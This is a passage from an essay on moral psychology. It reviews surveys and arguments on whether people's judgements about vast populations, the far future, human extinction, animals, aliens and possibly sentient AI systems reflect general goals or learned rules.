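Greene (2017) replied in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* that one limit of this kind of learning is that it needs feedback. When Railton's rat takes a wrong turn and doesn't hear the food tray click open, it turns back. But someone who is wrong about whether ten trillion mediocre lives are better than ten billion superb ones will never find out.

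A strange case can still have familiar parts. In *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill makes this point about a dilemma in which we can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people by dropping one person from a footbridge into its path. Few of us have faced that choice, but most of us know about betrayal, using people, and choices with no good option. He adds that to trust our intuitions here, we would have to show that every important part is familiar and that combining the parts introduces nothing new. In Parfit's example, we are familiar with a dull life but not with ten trillion of them.

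Greene's remedy has a similar weakness, because reasoning depends on premises. If I multiply welfare by the number of people, I am assuming that multiplying is right, and I have checked this assumption only on cases involving about as many people as live in a town.

### Lives saved in a hundred years

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, asked about 3,000 American households to choose between two government programmes that cost the same, such as one that would save 100 lives now and one that would save 200 lives in 25 years. They varied the numbers to estimate how many future lives the median respondent considered equivalent to one life today. The estimates were 2.3 lives saved in five years, 6 in 25 years and about 45 in a hundred years.

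Respondents discounted the near future much more steeply than the distant one. If the five-year rate had continued for a century, one life today would have been worth 2.3²⁰ future lives, or about 17 million, rather than 45. Responses also varied widely around the median. 47% of respondents preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 in a century, while about 10% chose the future programme even when it saved fewer people.

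People were more likely to choose the present programme when it saved relatively more lives or when the alternative was further off. But many of those who always chose it gave factual reasons. In a survey of the Washington area, with delays of 25 and 50 years, 31% said that technology would provide other ways to save people in the future, and 15% said that the future was uncertain. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible, whenever those people live, could give either reason. Another 32% said that one should live day by day, which sounds more like a rule.

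Shane Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, tested how much such results depend on the question. He gave 401 people different versions of a survey and found that the value they seemed to place on future lives varied widely with the version. In many versions, people showed no preference for present generations at all. He explains that different questions bring different considerations to mind, such as uncertainty.

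In *Valuing future life and future lives*, Frederick (2006) distinguishes expecting less benefit from a future outcome from caring less about a benefit because it is in the future. Suppose a man chooses to save 100 people now rather than 200 in a century because he expects medicine to save the 200 anyway. Asked whether a death from pollution is worse now or in a century, he says that the two are equally bad. His answers are consistent, but a researcher who infers a discount rate from each will confuse expectations with values and conclude that his values changed.

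This explanation is incomplete if people give different answers when all the relevant facts are the same. To test this, we would have to tell every respondent that both programmes are certain to work and that nothing else will save these people and then vary only the wording.

### Choosing between populations

Caviola and colleagues removed most of the uncertainty by telling people how happy the members of each population were. In nine experiments with 5,776 participants, people cared about both total and average welfare. They even thought it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average, as in the example with −100 and −89. Participants gave more weight to the total when prompted to reflect.

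A person can consistently care about both standards, since a utility function can include a total and an average. The effect of reflection is harder to reconcile with the view that these answers express a settled goal. Either the participants who answered without reflecting had a goal and misapplied it, or participants worked out part of their view during the experiment.

Other answers are hard to reconcile. Participants thought that creating a happy person was about as good as creating an equally unhappy person was bad. If so, two happy people should more than make up for one unhappy person. But Caviola and colleagues also asked what ratio of happy to unhappy people would make participants willing to press a button to create a new world. The average answer was roughly 100 to 1, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing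 worst-case outcomes*. So participants would apparently approve of a world with two happy people for every unhappy one if someone created it one person at a time, but refuse to create it all at once.

Part of the explanation may be that people don't want to cause pain themselves, even if they think a world with more pleasure is better. In a small pilot study that Caviola and colleagues cite, 14 people considered pressing a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused, and none would accept less than 800 minutes of pleasure. This reluctance to cause pain looks like a rule against harming people, and it can coexist with a goal.

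In *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, written for The Unjournal, Stijn Bruers (2025) has only weak confidence in the finding that happy and unhappy additions count equally, because he expects people's answers to depend heavily on which other populations they can choose from. He also says that some of the results seem to contradict each other and that framing effects are hard to avoid in such surveys. If people's answers do depend on the other options, like preferring soup to curry only when salad is on the menu, no utility function that depends only on the population itself could represent these judgements.

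### The last fifth of humanity

Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the bigger difference was between the two wars, because only the war that kills everyone ends human history. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of this to 1,251 people in Britain. The outcomes were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. If we count only immediate deaths, the difference between the first two outcomes is four times as large as the difference between the last two.

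Among those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, only 23% thought the second gap was bigger. Schubert and colleagues gave other participants one of four other versions. One replaced people with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and a fourth described that future as wonderful, with no war, crime or depression. The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans and used two of the versions with 196 Oxford students.

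| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | |
| Reminder of a long future | 50% | 39% | |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the bigger one. The American result for sterility could be due to chance.*

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people answering the basic question focus on the victims and neglect what happens afterwards. The shift in answers between the reminder and the wonderful future looks like goal-directed judgement, because participants who learned that more was at stake put more weight on survival. The effect of the reminder itself is weaker evidence of such judgement. Everyone already knows that an extinct species has no future, so the reminder gave participants hardly any new information. Like the hurried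 seminarians, participants may have had a goal but not noticed that it applied. Or they may have taken a request to "remember" the long term as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

Because each participant saw only one version, we can't tell how many would have changed their minds. The comparison among the students is also shaky because Schubert and colleagues left out those who didn't rank the outcomes in the expected order. This excluded 34% of the students who got the basic question, but only 15% of those who read about the wonderful future.

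Among people with a long-standing interest in the subject, 28 considered reducing such risks the most important cause and ranked the outcomes as expected. Of these, 24 found extinction uniquely bad on the basic question, without prompting. Some may have joined the cause because they already cared about the long-term future. Others may have learned the answer from the community, where Parfit's example is well known.

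*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys from 2022 to 2024 in the United States and China. About two-thirds of participants said that extinction within a century would be bad, while 7–9% said it would be good. Americans' strongest reasons why it would be bad included a duty to protect future generations, the loss of human progress and the pain of those who died. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". In another, participants who ranked it against seven other issues put it sixth on average, behind law and order but ahead of transport.

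Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities by changing their beliefs. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve top priority. Some first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million. Their median answer about extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others, presumably because the city question reminded them how much more was at stake in extinction. But when they weighed extinction against issues such as healthcare and education, they gave it no more priority than the others did. In another experiment, a 10–15 minute lesson on multiplying probabilities by stakes didn't change people's priorities either.

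If people's priorities followed from a goal and their beliefs about how to achieve it, we would expect the priorities to change when the beliefs did. Coleman and colleagues suggest that the priorities may be relatively fixed. Participants may instead have made up the 20% and the 9.5% when asked, rather than reporting real beliefs, as people do with prices for unfamiliar goods. The priorities may not be very fixed either. On a scale from −3 to +3, untreated participants leaned towards extinction in the first experiment (+0.5) and towards the other issues in the second (−0.7), although the experiments were two months apart and asked nearly the same question.

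### When nothing is at stake

The economist Robin Hanson, whose posts *Our Thinking* reprints, attributes some of this to distance. He draws on research finding that people think more abstractly about distant things than near ones, whether the distance is in time, in space or between social groups. Students imagine studying next year as doing well at school, and studying tomorrow as reading a textbook. Hanson infers that we focus on grand values and neglect what is feasible when we consider the far future.

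He also cites three studies of how people describe their goals. Participants who rated a list of goals for importance seemed to care about others as much as themselves. But when they described in their own words what it was like to pursue their goals, they sounded mostly selfish. The participants called the detailed descriptions more realistic and the ratings more idealistic.

Someone may therefore sound principled about the year 3000 because she doesn't have to give anything up for her principles. In Coleman and colleagues' first survey, the median participant thought that 11% of the world's income should go towards preventing extinction and believed that 2% did, but nobody asked participants to contribute 11% of their own wages.

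But having nothing at stake can also make a judgement more trustworthy, which is why we don't let judges hear cases about their own relatives. Gary Watson thought a person's values were what she would endorse in a cool moment, and people tend to be calm when they think about the year 3000. To tell whether their concern is real, we could let them act on it at a small cost. For example, we could pay people £20 for a survey and let them secretly give £2 of it to seal a store of nuclear waste that would otherwise leak in a thousand years. If those who talk most about future generations give no more often than the rest, their stated principles probably don't guide what they do.

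Hanson's idea may also explain why participants cared so much about average welfare. He points out that it is easier to guess the average value of the presents your parents have given you than the total, because you can guess the average by remembering only a few. Similarly, someone who pictures a typical member of a population can judge average welfare immediately, but has to do more work to judge total welfare. This fits the finding that participants gave more weight to totals when prompted to reflect.

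Cropper and colleagues' results are harder for the theory to explain. If distance makes people idealistic, respondents should not have valued one life today as much as 45 lives a century from now. Hanson could say that choosing between two programmes put them in near mode by making them think about people alive now. But unless we know in advance which questions will have that effect, we could explain almost any answer this way.

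### What an unstable answer can mean

Suppose a woman says on Monday that future lives matter as much as present ones. On Thursday, in a survey with different wording, she chooses to save one person now rather than forty in a century. She may have no goal that covers the distant future, and may be improvising from whatever the wording brings to mind. She may have a clear goal but have made different assumptions about the facts. Or she may have a goal that settles only some comparisons.

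If a person's answers conflict because she lacks facts, supplying those facts should make her answers consistent, though she might still disagree with other people. About a quarter of Schubert and colleagues' British participants still didn't find extinction uniquely bad when told that the future would be wonderful. Some may have been confused, but others may have had a clear view that we owe nothing to people who will never exist.

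We can test whether a goal is incomplete by slightly improving one of the options. Suppose the woman can't choose between Parfit's population A and the trillions of people ten steps later. If she thinks they are exactly equally good, raising everyone's welfare in A from 90 to 91 should make her choose A, just as adding a pound to one of two equal sums of money would make it the better choice. If she still can't choose, her values don't compare the two populations precisely.

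She should still have no difficulty with a strange but easy case. If the same ten trillion people could have a welfare of either 1.6 or 2.6, anyone who cares about welfare at all should choose 2.6, however we phrase the question. Someone who has only rules for familiar situations might waver here too. Or she might answer correctly because she has a very general rule that more is better, but then it would be hard to say how her rule differs from a goal.

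An incomplete goal can still guide what someone does. A commenter on Alexander's essay suggested keeping all the standards that agree in ordinary life, judging each option by the standard that rates it lowest, and choosing the option that rates best on that basis. A woman who cares about both total and average welfare could then support the clinic and a cure for depression in population A, because both standards favour them. She would refuse to turn population A into the trillions, because that would make the average far worse. But neither standard requires this cautious rule, and no voter has faced such a choice, so we can't tell from anyone's conduct whether she would follow it.

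## Moral judgement about unfamiliar beings

Most of us have few rules for dealing with aliens, insects and machines. They are strange kinds of beings, whereas Parfit's populations consist of people and are strange because of their size.

Suppose a spacecraft crashes in a field and catches fire with two passengers inside. One looks like a heap of wet gravel but feels pain as keenly as we do. The other looks like a small child but is a doll and feels nothing. Tom knows this, and he has time to pull out only one. If his goal is to reduce suffering, he should rescue the one that looks like gravel. If he only has rules such as "protect children", he will probably rescue the doll, because it looks more like something his rules cover.

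If people have a general aim such as reducing suffering, their concern for a being should depend on its capacity to suffer, whatever its species or material. If they instead have rules for known categories, their concern should depend on which category the being belongs to or resembles.

Outside a story, Tom might leave the gravel behind because he doubts that gravel can feel anything, which would be a mistake about the facts. He might also have a general aim that isn't about suffering. Shepherd's *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies* discusses "Vulcans", who are conscious but never feel anything good or bad. If Tom would also rescue a Vulcan that looked like gravel, he cares about more than suffering, but he still isn't relying on a rule about humans.

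### Feeling and harm

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked website visitors to compare thirteen characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey applied one question to all 78 possible pairs, for example whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee is more able to feel pain. Eighteen of the questions were about mental capacities and six about the respondent's own attitudes. People completed 2,399 surveys.

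Two dimensions explained nearly all the differences in how people rated the characters' minds. *Experience* includes hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and *agency* includes self-control, memory and planning. God, for example, scored high on agency and low on experience. Respondents' answers about which character it would be more painful for them to harm correlated strongly with experience (*r* = 0.85) and only weakly with agency (*r* = 0.26). Their answers about who deserved punishment correlated strongly with agency (*r* = 0.82) and only weakly with experience (*r* = 0.22).

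This is roughly what we would expect if people care about suffering. But these correlations compare only thirteen characters, and ordinary adults were near the top on both dimensions. Someone who cared only about how similar each character was to herself would also have spared the woman before the frog. In addition, the question was about the respondent's own distress, and Tom might find it more painful to burn the doll than the gravel even if he knew that burning the gravel was worse.

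### Villains, forests and fish

Some rankings more clearly separate resemblance from the capacity to suffer. To measure how far people's moral concern extends, Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, had participants place 30 entities in an inner circle of concern (3 points), an outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or outside altogether (0). The 117 Americans in the first study averaged a total of 44 out of a possible 90.

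Family and friends ranked first, followed by four other groups of people, animals that the researchers classed as highly sentient, the natural environment, less sentient animals, plants and villains. The ranking did not depend only on the capacity to suffer. The environment ranked above less sentient animals, although a fish can probably suffer and a forest can't, and villains ranked below plants even though they can suffer as much as anyone.

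Someone who wants less suffering could explain her moral concern for the forest by pointing to the animals that live in it. She could also want to lock up a murderer because he makes others suffer, but that would give her no reason to ignore his own pain. Her family's high position is easier to explain, because the scale defines the inner circle partly by personal responsibility. A mother who cared equally about every child's pain might still put her own son there because she is responsible for his care.

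In another of these studies, 91 people also rated how much fear and pain each entity could feel. Those who thought the entities could feel more had somewhat wider circles of concern (*r* = 0.30). The participants then imagined a dictator who would wipe out a group, such as chimpanzees, ants or people from their home town, unless they volunteered to die in its place. Their willingness to volunteer was almost unrelated to their beliefs about feeling (*r* = 0.06) but modestly related to the width of their circles (*r* = 0.27).

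In the last study, 89 Australian students could write in support of legal personhood for Tommy, a captive chimpanzee. Each extra point on the scale raised a student's odds of writing by about 6%, so a one-standard-deviation difference (11.5 points) roughly doubled them. This is some evidence that people's stated concern affects what they do in an unfamiliar case. However, the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.041), and while the students were still filling in the survey, the experimenters handed them a note saying that this cause had motivated the research. Some students may have written to please the experimenters.

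### Equal minds, different species

The fairest comparison is between a human and an animal with the same mental capacities. Caviola and Greene write in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* that people give humans higher moral status than animals even when the animals' capacities are equal or higher. Philosophers use the term *speciesism* for valuing individuals differently because of their species.

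Lucius Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber developed a questionnaire to measure speciesism, the tendency to give beings different moral worth because of their species, in *The Moral Standing of Animals* (2019). People's scores were stable over four weeks and helped predict whether they would give money or time to help animals. Participants valued some species less than others even after the researchers accounted for beliefs about how intelligent and sentient the animals were.

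In *Humans First* (2022), Caviola and other colleagues explicitly told participants the mental capacities of the humans and animals they were judging. Across six studies with 2,217 participants, most people prioritized humans over animals even when the animals had equal or more advanced minds. Mental capacity still made a difference, but participants thought it mattered more for animals than for humans.

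These participants may not have believed what the researchers told them. Someone who reads about a chimpanzee with a more advanced mind than a particular man may assume that the man has a richer mental life than described, or may think of his parents, who would grieve for him. To rule out these possibilities, researchers would have to check what participants believed about both individuals and about everyone their deaths would affect.

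People also seem to apply different moral rules to animals. *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (2021), another paper by Caviola and colleagues, reports ten studies in which 4,662 participants judged whether it is acceptable to harm a few individuals to save many. They found this more acceptable when all the individuals were animals than when all were humans. Someone who only wants to minimise suffering should approve in both cases, and someone who thinks it always wrong to sacrifice one individual for others should approve in neither.

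Part of the reason was that participants thought animals suffer less. But the difference remained when the researchers described animals that could suffer more than some humans. Participants were most reluctant to sacrifice humans, followed by dogs, chimpanzees and pigs. Familiarity may partly explain this order, since few people would say that a dog has a richer mind than a chimpanzee, but many live with dogs.

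In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Matti Wilks and colleagues asked 622 people, including children aged five to nine, to choose between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs. The children often chose to save several dogs rather than one person, and most chose ten pigs over one person. Almost all the adults chose to save one person even over a hundred animals.

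Wilks and colleagues infer that people probably learn to put humans so far ahead of animals. That alone doesn't make it a rule, since people can learn goals too, as Ruth learned to want to be a doctor. Children may also learn facts as they grow up, such as that people make long-term plans which death would cut short. But most adults still favour humans when an experimenter says that the animal's mind is just as advanced, which suggests that such facts aren't the only reason they do so.

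### Beings nobody has met

One of our customs is to eat animals. According to Nautilus' *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights*, the film character E.T. challenges the idea that species matters morally, partly because we have no history of eating his kind. In *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less* (2016), Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan described animals to people as more or less intelligent. The description affected how much moral standing people gave to tapirs and to a fictional animal, but not to pigs.

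So these participants applied a general principle to the unfamiliar animals and a custom to the familiar one. Similarly, the students who changed university exercised out of habit in the old setting and according to their intentions in the new one. If this holds more widely, we shouldn't assume that people who meet something new must borrow a rule from the nearest familiar case. However, intelligence is not the same as the capacity to suffer, and nobody had to give up a food they ate for the sake of the fictional animal.

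Another way to look for an aim behind a rule is to imagine a being that is hurt by different things. Smith, in *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, points out that what harms someone depends on their body. We mustn't punch or slash human beings, because that damages them, but an alien might not be harmed in the same way. Suppose the gravel passenger doesn't notice punches but is in agony when anyone sprinkles salt on it. If Tom wants to avoid hurting it, he should ask what hurts it or watch how it reacts. If he has only learned a list of things one doesn't do to others, he will avoid punching it but won't think to keep salt away from it.

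Researchers can vary a machine's features one at a time. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), Ali Ladak, Jamie Harris and Jacy Reese Anthis described AI systems to 1,163 people and asked how wrong it would be to harm them. They ran a *conjoint experiment*, which combines features at random so that researchers can measure the effect of each one separately. All eleven features made harming the system seem more wrong. A humanlike body and sociable qualities, such as cooperating and expressing emotion, had some of the largest effects.

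The humanlike body may have affected participants the way the doll does, or they may have taken it as a sign of feelings, since we usually tell whether people are in pain from their faces and voices. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling participants that two machines suffer equally and giving only one of them a face. If participants still care more about the one with the face, resemblance itself matters to them.

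In surveys, people show some concern for machines that feel. Anthis and colleagues report in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025) that 38% of American adults in 2023 supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69% supported banning sentient AI. Someone could consistently support both, just as someone could want circuses to treat their elephants well and also to stop keeping them. Noemi Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. More respondents supported than opposed protecting the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. Ranking the environment above these AI systems resembles the ranking of forests above fish, since the environment as a whole has no experiences.

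A person who ignores a machine's cries may want to reduce suffering but think that only living things can suffer. Philosophers disagree about whether that is true. Pober and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, argue that conscious experience can arise in many kinds of material. Critics say that humanlike consciousness might require our biology, and they reply that an alien's or a machine's experience might be very different from ours. The person could therefore be treating what a machine is made of as evidence of whether it can suffer, so we would have to ask whether she would care if she were convinced that it felt pain.

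### When a principle favours the insects

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has long argued that strange minds could disrupt our moral thinking. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), he and Mara Garza suggest that our moral intuitions and theories might break down when we meet such minds, because both developed in a world without them.

Plausible principles can have startling results when we don't know who is conscious. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, begin with the principle that the concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experience. They consider it a reasonable scientific view that many insects may have at least a millionth of an average human's capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so together they would deserve as much concern as 10¹³ people, more than a thousand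 times the number alive.

In a related blog post, Schwitzgebel borrows the "yayfly" from a novel by Ned Beauman, an insect engineered to spend its few hours of adult life in bliss. Suppose there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that yayflies feel anything, and that if they do, each enjoys a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime. For the cost of supporting one person, we could breed 100 million a day for 100,000 days. The expected pleasure, in human lifetimes, is

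1/1,000 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10,000

(Schwitzgebel's post gives a thousand, but his figures multiply to ten thousand.) He says anyone who finds it wrong to prioritize the flies might consider whether classical utilitarianism is mistaken.

Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, argues that we should give at least some consideration to quintillions of beings, including invertebrates and some AI systems. But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think that he and two other recent writers who favour widening our concern draw more conservative conclusions than their principles suggest. According to Schwitzgebel, Sebo argues that we should keep humans around for now because wild insects probably suffer a great deal and will need human help. This argument treats keeping humans around as a means to helping insects, as we would expect from someone with a goal, but humans also have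 a self-interested reason to accept it.

A reader who accepted the principle may now reject it. Perhaps it only summarised how she feels about people and pets. Or perhaps she does have a goal but described it badly, like someone who says he wants to earn as much as possible but turns down a well-paid job on an oil rig. We could learn more by giving her the same calculation with crabs in place of humans. If she accepts that the insects outweigh the crabs but rejects the principle when they outweigh humans, she cares about species and not only about experience.

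Rules that have nothing to do with suffering can also fail when applied to strange minds. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel imagines "fission-fusion monsters", AI persons who can divide and merge at will. If one of them splits into a thousand the day before an election and plans to merge again afterwards, someone who has only the rule "one person, one vote" must hand out a thousand ballots. Someone who wants everyone to have an equal say can look for another way to achieve that, but she may not know what an equal say means for such a voter.

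### Loyalty to humans as a goal

Favouring humans can come from a goal rather than a rule. Someone could want a state of the world in which humans do well, and work towards it for decades by whatever means she finds. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to our species in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that it would be best to get rid of us, and he thought the question to ask a human at that point is which side she is on.

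Most experiments on speciesism can't distinguish this loyalty from a rule, because they present a human and an animal and ask whom to save. Someone with only the rule "when you have to choose, choose the human" would answer the same way as someone devoted to humanity. But the devoted person should also look for ways to protect humans even when nobody has presented her with a choice. Yet in one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys, Americans gave preventing human extinction a fairly low priority. Many of them probably thought extinction unlikely, but we would still expect a higher priority if the survival of humanity were one of their main goals.

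Loyalty to humans might also be a special case of a rule to side with one's own group. Caviola and Greene note that people favour their own group even when an experimenter forms the groups by something as arbitrary as which colours they like. We could test this with a game in which humans and friendly aliens play on mixed teams. A player who wants humans to do well should still care about the humans on the other team, while a player who sides with whichever group she is placed in should help an alien teammate at those humans' expense.

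*Humans First* also found that many participants thought every species should put its own members first. This makes loyalty to humans look more like a mother's loyalty to her children, since she can want her own to win and still think it right for other mothers to back theirs. But people may learn "stand by your own kind" as they learn any other norm, so we can't tell from their answers about other species whether they have a goal of their own.

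We could also ask people whether they would keep their partiality toward humans. Suppose a pill would make someone care equally about equal suffering in any species. If she wants humans to do well, she has a reason to refuse the pill that she wouldn't have if she only followed the rule "choose the human". But as with the button that removes a desire, her answer may show what she endorses more clearly than what guides her choices.

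Her answer would be better evidence of her goals if she first learned how much the animals can feel and how differently young children choose, and if she then had to act on it. For example, an experimenter could offer to divide her monthly donation among charities according to how much suffering each relieves, whatever the species. If she says she would take the pill but privately turns down this offer, she may not want to lose her partiality. If she accepts, and is still content a year later that most of her money goes to chickens, her preference for humans was probably not a lasting goal.
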